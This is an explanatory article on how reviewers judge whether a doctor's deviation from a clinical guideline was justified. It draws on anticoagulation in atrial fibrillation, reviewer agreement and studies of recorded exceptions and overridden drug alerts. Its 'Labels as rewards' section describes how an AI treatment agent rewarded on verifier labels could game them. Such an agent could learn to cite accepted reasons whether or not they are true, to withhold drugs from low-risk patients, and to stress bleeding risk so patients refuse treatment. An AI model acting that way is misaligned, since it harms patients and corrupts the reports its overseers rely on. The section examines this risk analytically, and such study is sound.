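# Establishing whether a deviation from a clinical guideline was justified

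## What a justified deviation is and why it is hard to label

Clinical guidelines are published recommendations on how to treat patients with a given condition. Specialist societies and national institutes write them, mostly from research on groups of patients. Doctors sometimes depart from them because a particular patient differs from those groups. A *deviation* is a treatment decision that differs from what the applicable guideline recommends for the patient. An *exception claim* is the decision maker's record that the deviation was right for this patient, with a reason. A colleague, a hospital committee, a court, or a developer training an AI agent to make treatment decisions may later have to judge the claim. Their verdict (justified, unjustified or uncertain) is the claim's *label*.

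An 82-year-old woman has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She scores four points on CHA2DS2-VASc, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in such patients, with two points for her age, one for her blood pressure and one for her sex. The 2023 American guideline recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily, for women with three points or more (quoted in CMS's *Quality ID #326*, a specification from the US agency that runs Medicare). NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, sets the threshold at two, so she should have the drug under either guideline. But she has fallen four times in the past year, and her doctor worries that a fall on an anticoagulant could make her bleed into the brain. He doesn't prescribe the drug and writes "repeated falls"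 in her record, and three years later she has not had a stroke.

Whether he was right depends on what "justified" means, and people who review such decisions use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "justified"

A deviation is *justified in advance* if it was reasonable given what the decision maker knew, or could have known, at the time. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* describes a roughly similar rule in German law, under which a deviation counts as a treatment error only if the guideline represents the current standard and the departure was not justified in the individual case. Medical experts then have to assess this. The paper also advises doctors to record their reasons so they can later show that they knew the guideline and departed from it on purpose.

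For the 82-year-old woman, advance justification depends on how falls affect the risk of bleeding. Mitchell, Elmasry and colleagues (2023), in *Anticoagulant use in older persons at risk for falls*, report that the guideline NICE updated in 2021 tells doctors not to withhold anticoagulants solely because of age or risk of falls. Newer evidence gives this some support. Regina, Girod and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of major bleeding in recurrent fallers receiving anticoagulation for atrial fibrillation*, followed 2,154 Swiss patients on anticoagulants and found no clear link between recurrent falls and major bleeding after adjusting for age, earlier bleeding, high blood pressure and cancer. The hazard ratio was 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.82), which does not rule out an increase of about 80%. *History of falls in patients with atrial fibrillation* cites other studies that linked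 falls to major bleeding and to bleeding inside the skull. The Swiss analysis also excluded patients who were not taking an anticoagulant, including any whose doctors had withheld it because of falls. Because the Swiss result was published in 2025, a reviewer can hold a doctor to it for a decision made in 2026 but not for one made in 2020.

What a doctor could have known includes facts about the patient as well as the literature. *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity*, a review, argues that a history of falls should lead doctors to look for treatable causes rather than automatically stop the anticoagulant. If a doctor never asked why his patient kept falling, his claim that the deviation was justified looks weak, however well she does afterwards.

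*The adherence paradox*, a study of breast cancer care, quotes Schulz and colleagues, who hold that a doctor must deviate when the patient's situation requires it. On that view, a doctor can also be wrong to follow the guideline, but a doctor who follows it makes no exception claim that could be labeled.

*Justified by result* means that the patient did better than she would have done under the guideline. The fact that she had no stroke does not establish this, since she might well have had no stroke on the drug either. A decision can be justified in advance without being justified by result, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose she had bled into the brain a month earlier, her doctor sensibly withheld the drug, and a clot then caused a stroke that the drug would have prevented. His decision was justified in advance but not by result. Or suppose he withheld the drug out of habit, and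 an undetected weak blood vessel would have burst if she had taken it. His decision was then justified by result, although he made it carelessly. Reviewers who know how the case ended can easily confuse the two kinds of justification and judge the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly, an error known as *outcome bias*.

Some reviewers check whether the reason falls into a *recognised exception category* instead of asking either question. Agencies that score thousands of doctors need a rule they can apply without reading every record closely. In the United States, the score is usually a fraction, with the patients who qualify for a treatment in the denominator and those who got it in the numerator. The eCQI Resource Center's *Denominator exception*, an official definition last updated in June 2026, describes an exception as a reason for removing from the denominator a patient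 who did not get the treatment. It sorts these reasons into medical, patient and system reasons.

CMS's sample calculation for atrial fibrillation shows the effect. Of 110 eligible patients, 60 got an anticoagulant, 10 did not for a documented medical reason, 10 did not for a documented patient reason, and 20 did not with no reason given. The doctor submitted no data for the other 10, so they don't count toward the score. The 20 patients with documented reasons are exceptions and drop out of the denominator, so the doctor scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. If they had stayed in, the score would be 60 out of 100. If the doctor had also documented an acceptable reason for the 20 with no reason given, the score would be 60 out of 60, with no change in how anyone was treated.

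The specification's examples of medical reasons are a procedure that closes off the part of the heart where clots tend to form, and enrolment in a clinical trial. Because these are only examples, a doctor could presumably also enter "repeated falls", even though NICE rejects that reason when it stands alone. The categories have also changed over time. In the 2019 edition, CMS's *Quality ID #326 (NQF 1525): Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter*, trial enrolment was a system reason with its own code. By 2026 it was an example of a medical reason, and the measure no longer had a system category. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of new measures for atrial fibrillation, goes further and excludes patients whenever the clinician determines that the care is inappropriate for them. This criterion cannot be used to check the clinician's judgement because it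 depends entirely on that judgement.

Researchers who measure adherence to guidelines also use lists of valid reasons for deviating. Konijnendijk, Boere-Boonekamp and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool*, studied how Dutch doctors and nurses responded to suspected child abuse. They counted a skipped guideline step as adherence if the professional had a reason on their list. One listed reason was that the professional no longer had suspicions, so a nurse who dropped a well-founded suspicion too early would have counted as adherent. Counted this way, adherence in the health records was between 80% and 100% for all but one of the recommended steps.

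Last, a deviation may be right because it follows the patient's *informed choice*. NICE tells doctors to let personal preferences as well as clinical risk guide the choice of treatment. If the 82-year-old woman understands that the drug would lower her risk of stroke and still does not want it, many people would call the deviation justified whatever the probabilities. Nobody asked her, which seems to be common. Mitchell and colleagues report that prescribers who cite falls often do not discuss them with the patient. They also report that patients tend to put more weight on preventing a stroke than on avoiding a bleed, although individuals vary widely.

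Not everyone accepts the patient's wishes as a valid reason to deviate. *Characterising deviation from treat-to-target strategies for early rheumatoid arthritis* counted 896 deviations from a treatment protocol and classed 56.7% of them as non-permissible, including 221 made for patient-related reasons. Many of those 221 might have been permissible under a rule like the American one, which accepts documented patient reasons. If all of them had been, the non-permissible share would have been 32%, even though the doctors had acted the same way.

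Even when a patient's choice can justify a deviation, it matters how the patient came to make it. According to *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, the "informed dissent" exception code in Scottish general practices covered both people who declined treatment and people who had refused to attend a review after three invitations in a year. The second group may never have been told about the care they were recorded as refusing. CMS's *Testing of Denominator and Numerator Exclusions and Denominator Exceptions* asks measure designers to consider whether the provider can influence the patient's preference. For example, a doctor who dwells on an anticoagulant's bleeding risk and only briefly mentions stroke can lead a patient to refuse the drug, then record the refusal as the reason for the deviation.

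So the note "repeated falls" probably passes as a medical reason in the American scheme. It is doubtful as a justification in advance, and it does not qualify as the patient's own choice. It can also be unclear whether a decision is a deviation at all. In *Clinical practice guideline adherence in oncology*, an interview study, Australian cancer clinicians described tailoring recommended treatment to frail patients, and it remained unclear whether this was variation that the guideline allows or non-adherence. Whether the decision about the woman of 82 was justified by its result is harder to establish, because that depends on events that happen late and on the outcome of the option not chosen, which can't be observed.

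### Outcomes that arrive late

The American guideline's treatment threshold corresponds to about a 2% yearly risk of stroke or other clot-related events. A patient at that threshold has roughly a one in 600 chance of such an event in a given month. A reviewer who checks a month after the decision will therefore find that almost none of these patients have had one, whether or not they took the drug.

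Waiting to see what happens to the patient is of limited help. In the Swiss cohort, over a median follow-up of three years, about 10% of patients had a first major bleed and 28% of the recurrent fallers died. If the 82-year-old woman dies of pneumonia in the second year, nobody will find out whether an anticoagulant would have made a difference in the fourth. The guideline and the drugs may also change in the meantime.

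Anyone who needs a label before the outcome is known must in practice judge the reasoning in the record. This is sensible, but it establishes whether the deviation was justified when the decision was made, not whether it helped the patient. A hospital that wants to learn which exceptions helped patients, but labels them within a month, is therefore answering a different question, perhaps without noticing.

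### The outcome that nobody sees

Even if the reviewer waits ten years, they cannot observe the treatment's effect on this patient. Statisticians explain why with the idea of *potential outcomes*. Each patient has two, one with the treatment and one without it, and the effect is the difference between them. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the other, called the *counterfactual outcome*, or calculate the difference.

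In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups are alike on average and the difference between their stroke rates estimates the drug's average effect. The trial does not show how the drug affected any individual patient.

In a hypothetical large trial of an anticoagulant, 10% of untreated patients and 4% of treated patients have a stroke over several years, counting strokes from clots and from bleeding together. The drug may prevent strokes in more than 6% of patients, because it can also cause bleeding in the brain and so may give some patients a stroke they would not otherwise have had. Every patient belongs to one of four types: those who have a stroke either way, those who have one only without the drug, those who have one only with the drug, and those who have none either way.

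Of the 4% of treated patients who had a stroke, some may have had it because of the drug and others would have had it anyway, but the trial cannot separate them. The drug could have caused none of these strokes or all of them, so it causes a stroke in somewhere between 0% and 4% of patients. The drug lowers the overall stroke rate by 6 percentage points, which is the share of patients in whom it prevents a stroke minus the share in whom it causes one. If it causes no strokes, it prevents them in 6% of patients. If it causes strokes in 4%, it must prevent them in 10%.

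| Type of patient | Share if the drug causes no strokes | Share if it causes as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke either way | 4% | 0% |
| Stroke only without the drug | 6% | 10% |
| Stroke only with the drug | 0% | 4% |
| No stroke either way | 90% | 86% |

Both columns, and everything between them, produce exactly the same trial results. The limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Starting Small* (2024) gives their formula. The share of patients whom a treatment harms is at least the amount by which it raises the rate of bad outcomes, or zero if it lowers the rate. That share is at most the share of treated patients who do badly or the share of untreated patients who do well, whichever is smaller.

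A bigger trial would estimate the 10% and the 4% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range between the columns. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that this is because randomisation gives no information about how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) remarks that people commonly misunderstand this, and that the probability of benefit cannot be determined without strong, untestable assumptions. If we assume that the drug never causes a stroke, it saves exactly 6% of patients. If we instead assume that a patient's outcome with the drug is statistically independent of her outcome without it, the drug saves 9.6% and harms 3.6%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* adds that the ends of the range occur only under extreme conditions, so the true value may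 well lie between them, but the trial does not show where.

The woman who went without the drug had no stroke, so a reviewer might label her deviation "justified by result". As far as strokes go, that label would be right in fewer than one case in twenty. Among 100 untreated patients like those in the trial, 90 have no stroke, and at most 4 of these 90 would have had one on the drug. For the other 86 or more, the decision made no difference to whether they had a stroke. A bad outcome is more informative, since between 6 and 10 of the 10 untreated patients who do have a stroke would have avoided it on the drug.

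One could fairly object that she is not like the patients in the trial. An exception claim asserts this, and data can sometimes bear on it. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that applying the same bounds separately within each group of similar patients gives the tightest range that the data allow. Suppose a brain scan divides the trial's patients into two equal halves, those with some visible sign and those without it. In the half with the sign, 2% have a stroke untreated and 6% have one on the drug. In the other half, the rates are 18% and 2%. The overall rates are still 10% and 4%. But the drug must cause a stroke in at least 4% of patients with the sign, so it causes a stroke in 2% to 4% of patients across the whole trial. Without the scan, the range started at zero.

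The exception "withhold the drug from patients with this sign" would now have good support, but only as a claim about the group. Even in the half of patients who have the sign, the drug may prevent a stroke in up to 2%, and no amount of this kind of trial data can identify those patients. Evidence from a well-chosen group can support a claim about one person, and that is probably all anyone should ask of a justification given in advance. It still doesn't show what would have happened to that person.

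The decision to give a drug also depends on values. *Starting Small* describes a rule for choosing the action that does best in the worst case, among all combinations of harm and benefit compatible with the data. In the example, if a decision maker counts a stroke caused by the drug as worse than a stroke the drug could have prevented, the worst case is the right-hand column of the table, with 10% saved and 4% harmed. Anyone who considers a caused stroke more than two and a half times as bad as one left unprevented would then withhold the drug from everybody, on the same evidence that leads a guideline committee to recommend it.

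### Reviewers who disagree

Nobody can look up whether a deviation was justified, so most labels come from reviewers who read the record and give an opinion. They use one of two methods. In *implicit review*, they judge the care by their own professional standards. In *explicit review*, they check it against criteria written beforehand.

Two cardiologists who implicitly review the note "repeated falls" may well disagree. One may think of the stroke the drug would probably have prevented, and the other of a patient who bled. They may weigh the two harms differently or make different guesses about what a thin record leaves out, or one may be asking whether the decision was reasonable and the other whether it worked. Explicit reviewers using the CMS criteria only have to check whether the record contains a medical reason, so they will usually agree. Whoever wrote the criteria had already settled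 the disagreement by deciding which reasons to accept, and different writers settle it differently, as the arthritis protocol and the American measures show.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters because two reviewers who each say "justified" most of the time will often agree, even without reading the record.

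Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 exception claims, and each calls 90 of them justified. Both say "justified" for 84 claims and both say "unjustified" for 4, so they agree on 88%. If each had assigned 90 "justified" labels at random, on average both would say "justified" for 81% of claims (0.9 times 0.9) and both would say "unjustified" for 1% (0.1 times 0.1), giving 82% agreement by chance. The reviewers' agreement is 6 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 6 divided by 18, or 0.33.

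Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose the reviewers again agree on 88 of 100 claims, but each calls only 50 of them justified, so that both say "justified" in 44 and both say "unjustified" in 44. Chance would now give 50% agreement, and kappa is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76. Kappa has more than doubled, although the raw agreement is the same. This makes kappas hard to compare between studies with different mixes of cases, and some people consider it a defect. But in the lopsided case, the second reviewer agrees on only 4 of the 10 claims that the first calls unjustified. The low kappa reflects this disagreement, which the 88% hides and which matters if the purpose is to find the bad exceptions.

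The 12 disputed claims could be labeled "uncertain". This is honest, but it leaves 84 justified claims and only 4 unjustified ones, too few to show much about what a bad exception looks like. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong label. If both trained when doctors routinely withheld anticoagulants from people who fell, they may both wrongly accept "repeated falls" as a justification.

### Labels as rewards

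Labels of this quality have always been used in audits and lawsuits, but developers can also use them to train AI agents. A *reward signal* is the number that a learning system receives for an action, and training makes actions that received high numbers more frequent. Suppose an agent recommends treatments and may deviate from the guideline if it files an exception claim. A *verifier*, who may be a person or another model, labels the claim, and the label determines the reward. The training process gets no information about the patient except through that reward. If verifiers wrongly accept "repeated falls" as a justification, the agent will increasingly withhold anticoagulants from people who fall, and its rising reward will make this look like improvement. Random errors across all kinds of claims slow learning but do less harm, because they partly cancel out over many cases. Errors associated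 with a recognisable kind of patient, or with a certain way of wording the claim, do not cancel out, so the agent learns them.

The choice among the four meanings of "justified" also affects what the agent learns. If the reward depends on the patient staying well, the agent can earn it by withholding drugs from people who were unlikely to have a stroke anyway. Rewarding the agent for giving a reason from an accepted category teaches it which reasons verifiers accept, without teaching it to recognize when those reasons are true. If an agent that talks to patients gets credit for deviations they agreed to, it has an incentive to describe the risk of bleeding at length and the risk of stroke briefly.

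## Doctors' recorded exceptions and overridden drug alerts

Many clinics and hospitals already collect exception claims. Their software displays a message when a patient isn't getting a recommended treatment or a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient. The doctor can go ahead anyway and enter a reason, usually chosen from a short list. Several groups of researchers have asked other clinicians to check these reasons against the patients' records. A developer who hired verifiers for an AI agent's exception claims would be doing much the same thing, so it helps to know how many claims the clinicians rejected and why.

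### Colleagues who checked 650 exceptions

Stephen Persell of Northwestern University and his colleagues ran one of these systems at a single medical centre in 2008. It reminded doctors about 16 quality measures covering coronary heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and preventive services. Doctors who thought a measure did not suit a patient could record a medical exception. A panel of peers then judged whether each exception was appropriate, inappropriate or of uncertain appropriateness.

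Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), a summary of the study for family doctors, reports that doctors recorded 650 exceptions in seven months. In 36 of these (5.5%), they used the tool without any medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 exceptions appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. Counting the 36 as failed claims lowers the approval rate to about 88%.

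The verdicts varied a good deal by condition. The table below combines figures from that summary with counts from Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, a trade-press report of the same study. The totals for coronary heart disease and heart failure are inferred from published percentages, so each may be off by one claim.

| Area | Claims | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive services | 336 | 334 | 2 (0.6%) | 0 |
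| Coronary heart disease | 101 | 84 | 7 (6.9%) | 10 |
| Diabetes | 93 | 75 | 10 (10.8%) | 8 |
| Heart failure | 84 | 82 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 614 | 575 | 19 (3.1%) | 20 |

More than half of the claims concerned preventive services, and the panel approved nearly all of those. Of the other 278 claims, it approved 87%, rejected 6% and was unsure about 7%. Almost one in five diabetes claims did not get clear approval. Reasons for skipping preventive care are probably easier to check. A woman without a cervix needs no cervical smear, whereas a doctor who leaves out a diabetes drug has to weigh its risks against its benefits. The 3.1% therefore describes this mix of claims and is probably too low a base rate for harder decisions.

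The researchers told doctors about the claims the panel had rejected, and in 8 of the 19 cases the doctor then changed the patient's care. According to Cardiovascular Business, feedback also led to a change in two of 12 uncertain cases. That makes 10 changes from 650 reviews, or one for every 65. Each review took less than five minutes, so a change in care required up to five and a half hours of reviewing. That is a lot of time if the aim is to improve care, but five minutes is not long to spend judging whether an exception was justified. The researchers concluded that the process had to become more efficient, and suggested dropping peer review for measures where doctors rarely recorded inappropriate exceptions.

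The eight changes are only weak evidence that the panel was right. A doctor may change course simply because three colleagues told him to, and the other 11 may have kept to their decision because they thought the panel was wrong or because the patient refused. In any case, the panel was judging only whether the decision was justified in advance.

### A true reason and a sufficient reason

To accept an exception claim, a reviewer has to believe that the stated reason is true of the patient and that it justifies the deviation. Some reasons justify the deviation whenever they are true. In 78 of Persell's 650 cases, the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that set off the reminder. A patient without diabetes doesn't need diabetes care, so the reviewer only has to check the diagnosis. The reviewers still seem to have disagreed with about eight of these 78 claims and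 been unsure about two. These counts are based on rates of 10.2% and 2.6% in Cardiovascular Business, which doesn't make clear what the rates refer to, though they cannot describe all the exceptions. If that reading is right, the reviewers disagreed with these factual claims three times as often as with exception claims in general.

Cardio-HIT, a study of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five American practices, used software to calculate performance on four drug measures for 2006 and 2007. Of the patients for whom a drug was recommended, 3.5% had an exception and no prescription. Reviewers read 538 randomly chosen records in which the software had reported an exception and also found one in 92.6% of them.

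This is good evidence that the reasons were in the records. It is weaker evidence that they were sufficient, because the manual reviewers were confirming the presence of a contraindication, an allergy or an intolerance. Clinicians in the same practices prescribed the recommended drug to many other patients who also had an exception on record. A note of asthma, for example, may lead one doctor to withhold a beta-blocker and another to prescribe it cautiously, so the note alone doesn't show which of them was right.

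The software did much worse with patients who had no recorded exception. Reviewers read 592 records that it had counted as failures of care, and in 74.6% they found either a prescription or a valid exception that it had missed. *Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012), a later paper by several members of Persell's group, concludes that only about a quarter of the apparent failures were real. A developer who labeled every deviation without a coded reason "unjustified" would have been wrong about the rest.

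Clinicians can also enter false information. Researchers who examined clinicians' entries in a decision-support form for scans of the lung arteries found 55 orders, 4.2% of the total, in which wrong data had prevented an interrupting alert. A verifier who sees only the form would accept all 55 orders. Most entries were accurate, and the researchers thought that only a small proportion of the errors might be deliberate.

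### What changes when pay depends on exceptions

Persell's doctors had no financial stake in their exceptions, and Global Family Doctor notes that the findings could differ where doctors do. General practitioners in the United Kingdom had such a stake, because the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national payment scheme, tied a quarter of their pay to 136 quality indicators. If a practice "exception reported" a patient, that patient was left out of the calculation at no cost to the practice. Some of the permitted reasons were left to the doctor's discretion, such as extreme frailty or a judgement that a drug was not clinically appropriate.

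A practice could therefore raise its income by excluding patients who had missed a target. Tim Doran of the University of Manchester and his colleagues looked for signs of this in data from 8,105 practices, 96% of the total in England. They concluded that such gaming was rare, as Contemporary Pediatrics reported in 2008. In 2008–9, the median exception rate across 8,229 practices was 2.7%, and the middle half of practices had rates between 1.9% and 3.9%. Logistical reasons accounted for 40.6% of exceptions, informed dissent (the code also used in Scotland) for 30.1%, and clinical contraindications for only 18.7%.

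These low rates make widespread abuse unlikely. But any inference from rates depends on a guess about how many exceptions honest practices would record, and it can't establish whether a particular patient's exception was justified. Suppose practices with similar patients exclude 3% of them, and one practice excludes 8%. If nothing else distinguishes that practice, five of every eight exclusions are more than an auditor would expect, but he can't tell which five. If he labels all eight unjustified, he is wrong about three, and he may be wrong about all of them if the practice looks after a large nursing home. If instead every practice excludes an extra 1% of patients for the money, the comparison won't detect it because no practice stands out.

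Persell's group later had both kinds of evidence for the same doctors. In 2008, they introduced reminders for four coronary artery disease treatments at four practices in suburban Chicago. From September 2009, they also sent each doctor monthly performance reports. That autumn, the medical group announced that 1.5% of doctors' pay would depend on quality scores, including scores for these four treatments. Patients with an exception and no drug did not count toward the score, as in CMS's measure for atrial fibrillation.

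Reminders alone had very little effect. After the reports and the incentive were added, scores rose on all four measures, and so did the number of exceptions. Prescribing did not rise for three of the four. The score for beta-blockers after a heart attack rose from 77% to 86.8%, although the share of patients taking one fell. On the measure for anti-clotting drugs such as aspirin, practices reached 99.7%, with 86.6% of patients on a drug and 13.2% excepted.

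Three physicians judged most of the exceptions they reviewed appropriate, although these trends alone would suggest gaming. Of 166 exceptions, they judged 145 (87.3%) appropriate, 19 (11.4%) inappropriate and 2 uncertain. The right comparison is with the first study's claims about coronary heart disease, of which the panel approved about 83%. Only 3.1% of all claims in that study were judged inappropriate, but that figure included all the easy preventive claims. The reviewers had also become stricter in one respect, since they now classed a claim as inappropriate if they asked the doctor to clarify it and got no answer. So there is no clear sign that the incentive made the claims worse.

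Most likely, doctors had always had reasons for withholding these drugs and started recording them only when doing so could increase their pay. Cardio-HIT had found many such unrecorded reasons. However, *Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the reports, because the two began at almost the same time. Also, 1.5% of pay is a small temptation compared with a quarter of pay. An AI agent in training is under more pressure than either group of doctors, because its reward may depend entirely on the verdict.

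How a scheme scores an accepted exception also matters. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, a paper from Japan, points out that excluding patients from the calculation gives doctors no credit for correctly recognising that a patient needs different care. It can even lower their score. If 8 of 10 patients count as well treated and one of the 8 is excluded, the score falls from 80% to 78%. Doctors paid according to such scores therefore benefit only from excluding patients who would have counted as poorly treated. Another way to handle exceptions is to let hospitals appeal individual cases, as in the national quality programme studied in *From exception to insight*. An appeal at least produces a verdict on each case, which the English comparisons never did.

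These studies fit the conclusion of a 2016 systematic review by Arts and colleagues. According to Konijnendijk and colleagues, who relied on the review when they counted excused steps as adherence, it found that valid reasons often support deviations from guidelines and that intentional deviations can also lead to good care. But that finding depends on how the reviewed studies defined "valid", and research on drug alerts shows that such definitions can differ a lot.

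### Overridden drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering system may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high, or that it interacts badly with another drug. These alerts often come from commercial drug databases, so overriding one is not always a deviation from a guideline. But the doctor is still setting aside written advice for a particular patient, and often gives a reason. Researchers have collected far more of these decisions than any other kind of exception claim. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues examined 157,483 alerts shown to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 82,889 of them, according to HealthExec's *Study*, a trade-press report.

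To decide which overrides are appropriate, researchers usually write criteria for each type of alert. They draw on guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and revise the criteria until the group agrees. Reviewers then apply the criteria to each patient's record, a method called explicit review. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), for example, overriding an allergy alert was inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, had not tolerated it since, and was not undergoing desensitisation. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) and found that reviewers agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, much higher than reviewers usually reach when they rely on their own judgement.

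The share of overrides judged appropriate, by contrast, ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Some of this variation reflects the type of alert. In Nanji's outpatient study, reviewers judged 53% of overrides appropriate overall, but 12% for alerts about kidney function and 92% for allergy alerts, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Results still differ widely between studies of the same type of alert, as the following figures for drug interactions show. The kappas cover all the alerts each study reviewed.

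| Overridden interaction alerts | Judged appropriate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 12% | 0.89 |
| Primary care, 2009–2011 | 68.2% | 0.84 |
| Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Six intensive care units, 2016–2017 | 82% | 0.89 |
| Same units, 2016, reason given as "Inaccurate warning" | 0% (0 of 15) | 0.87 |

The bottom two rows come from the same six units in Boston and from overlapping periods. The last row covers only 15 overrides, all by doctors who had chosen an unusual reason, but much of the gap between the rows comes from the reviewers' criteria. The reviewers in that smaller study called an override inappropriate whenever the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare that harm was. Under this rule, overriding an alert about a real interaction can hardly ever be acceptable. The paper concedes that few interaction alerts would be "inaccurate"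 by its definition, and suggests that doctors may have discounted the warnings because they were watching these patients closely. The criteria in the larger study included factors such as whether the patient already took the drug at home and what an earlier heart tracing showed. Both pairs of reviewers were highly consistent, but the two pairs could give opposite labels to a doctor who overrode the same alert.

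The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the quality of the alerts. In the larger intensive care study, 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate, whereas in a study of hospital inpatients, also led by Nanji, the figure was 2.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The intensive care units had recently switched to a commercial system that often flagged routine potassium and magnesium orders, and about half of their kidney alerts were trivial ones like these. The high rate there reflects how poor the alerts were. Similarly, an AI agent that deviates from a badly written guideline will look better than one that deviates from a good guideline, even if both reason equally well.

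Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether doctors then did what they had said they would. They sampled 496 overrides, eight at random from each of the 62 prescribers in 36 primary care practices who overrode interaction alerts most often. An expert panel judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate, and a pharmacist then reviewed the charts for those 338. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", and the criteria set a deadline for each test, such as two weeks for a digoxin level and three days for methotrexate. The panel had approved 121 overrides with this reason, but the pharmacist could confirm the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). Across all reasons, the doctor had done what the criteria required in 214 cases, or 63.3% of the approved overrides and 43% of the original sample.

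Unlike "patient is allergic", a reason like "will monitor" is a promise, so it is neither true nor false when the doctor makes the decision. A verifier who labels it immediately has to take it on trust. Checking for the blood test a few weeks later would take little effort and give an answer far sooner than waiting to see whether the patient has a stroke. If the doctor didn't monitor the patient, the condition attached to the override went unmet, but that doesn't show the override was wrong when the doctor made it.

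The kappa of 0.84 in this study measures agreement on whether the doctor had carried out the promised action, which a physician independently reviewed in 80 of the 338 charts. It does not measure agreement on whether the override was appropriate, although Poly and colleagues list it as if it did. Reviewers can agree more easily on whether a test took place within two weeks than on whether the patient should have received both drugs.

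In the first check, the panel screened out dangerous drug pairs but sent overrides with the reasons "patient has already tolerated combination", "no reasonable alternatives" and "other" on to chart review. By the paper's counts, all 80 overrides marked "other", with the explanation box left empty, were among the 338 judged appropriate. In at least 146 of the 158 rejected overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor or to adjust the dose. The pharmacist later found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of the 80, so most of these doctors may have been right. But an override was more likely to pass the panel if the doctor explained nothing than if the doctor promised to monitor, and a learning system rewarded on the panel's verdicts would quickly learn this pattern.

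### Harm after an override

If the labels are valid, patients should be harmed more often after overrides that reviewers called inappropriate. The larger intensive care study tested this on 2,448 overridden alerts in six units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two pharmacists applied the criteria and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Other reviewers then looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from using a drug, without knowing how each override had been labelled. This blinding kept them from introducing outcome bias.

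Patients got the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these led to a possible or definite adverse event. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, the researchers estimated that the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Their confidence interval, 4.63 to 7.71, looks too narrow, because with only 56 events it could hardly be tighter than about 3.6 to 10. Even so, a difference of this size would be very unlikely if the pharmacists had labeled the overrides at random.

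Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked at harm, and all five also reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. Some of this evidence rests on few adverse events. An earlier study in intensive care, summarised in PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), examined more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven.

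A difference between groups can support the labels as a whole and still leave each label open to doubt. If both rates in the Boston study refer to overrides after which the patient got the drug, about 13 of the 56 events must have followed inappropriate overrides and about 43 must have followed appropriate ones. Most of the harm therefore came after decisions that the pharmacists had judged appropriate, because there were so many more of them. About five in six of the inappropriate overrides led to no detected harm. Relabeling each case by its outcome would count about 43 appropriate overrides as errors and nearly 70 inappropriate ones as successes.

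The sixfold difference may also overstate how well the labels predict harm from the drugs. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. A very long interval can lead to a fatal rhythm. The researchers counted a corrected interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, and interval lengthening made up 36 of the 50 events they classed as serious. But the criteria for judging an override also included the interval before the drug. If reviewers treated a long starting interval as a reason not to override, as seems likely, the patients whose overrides were labeled "inappropriate" were already closer to 500 milliseconds than the others. Some would have exceeded it even without the drug, and the statistical adjustment did not include the starting interval.

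In the only life-threatening event, the patient came into hospital with an interval of 535 milliseconds, already above the threshold. A doctor overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's usual ritonavir, an HIV drug, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. Reviewers classed this as a potential adverse event, meaning that something other than the drug could have caused it. They put 52 of the 56 events in that class.

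The study also found that patients with inappropriate overrides stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. This is even harder to interpret, because very sick patients stay longer and also need more drugs that set off alerts. Overrides and long stays can therefore go together without either causing the other (*confounding by indication*). A longer stay also gives reviewers a longer period in which to notice an event.

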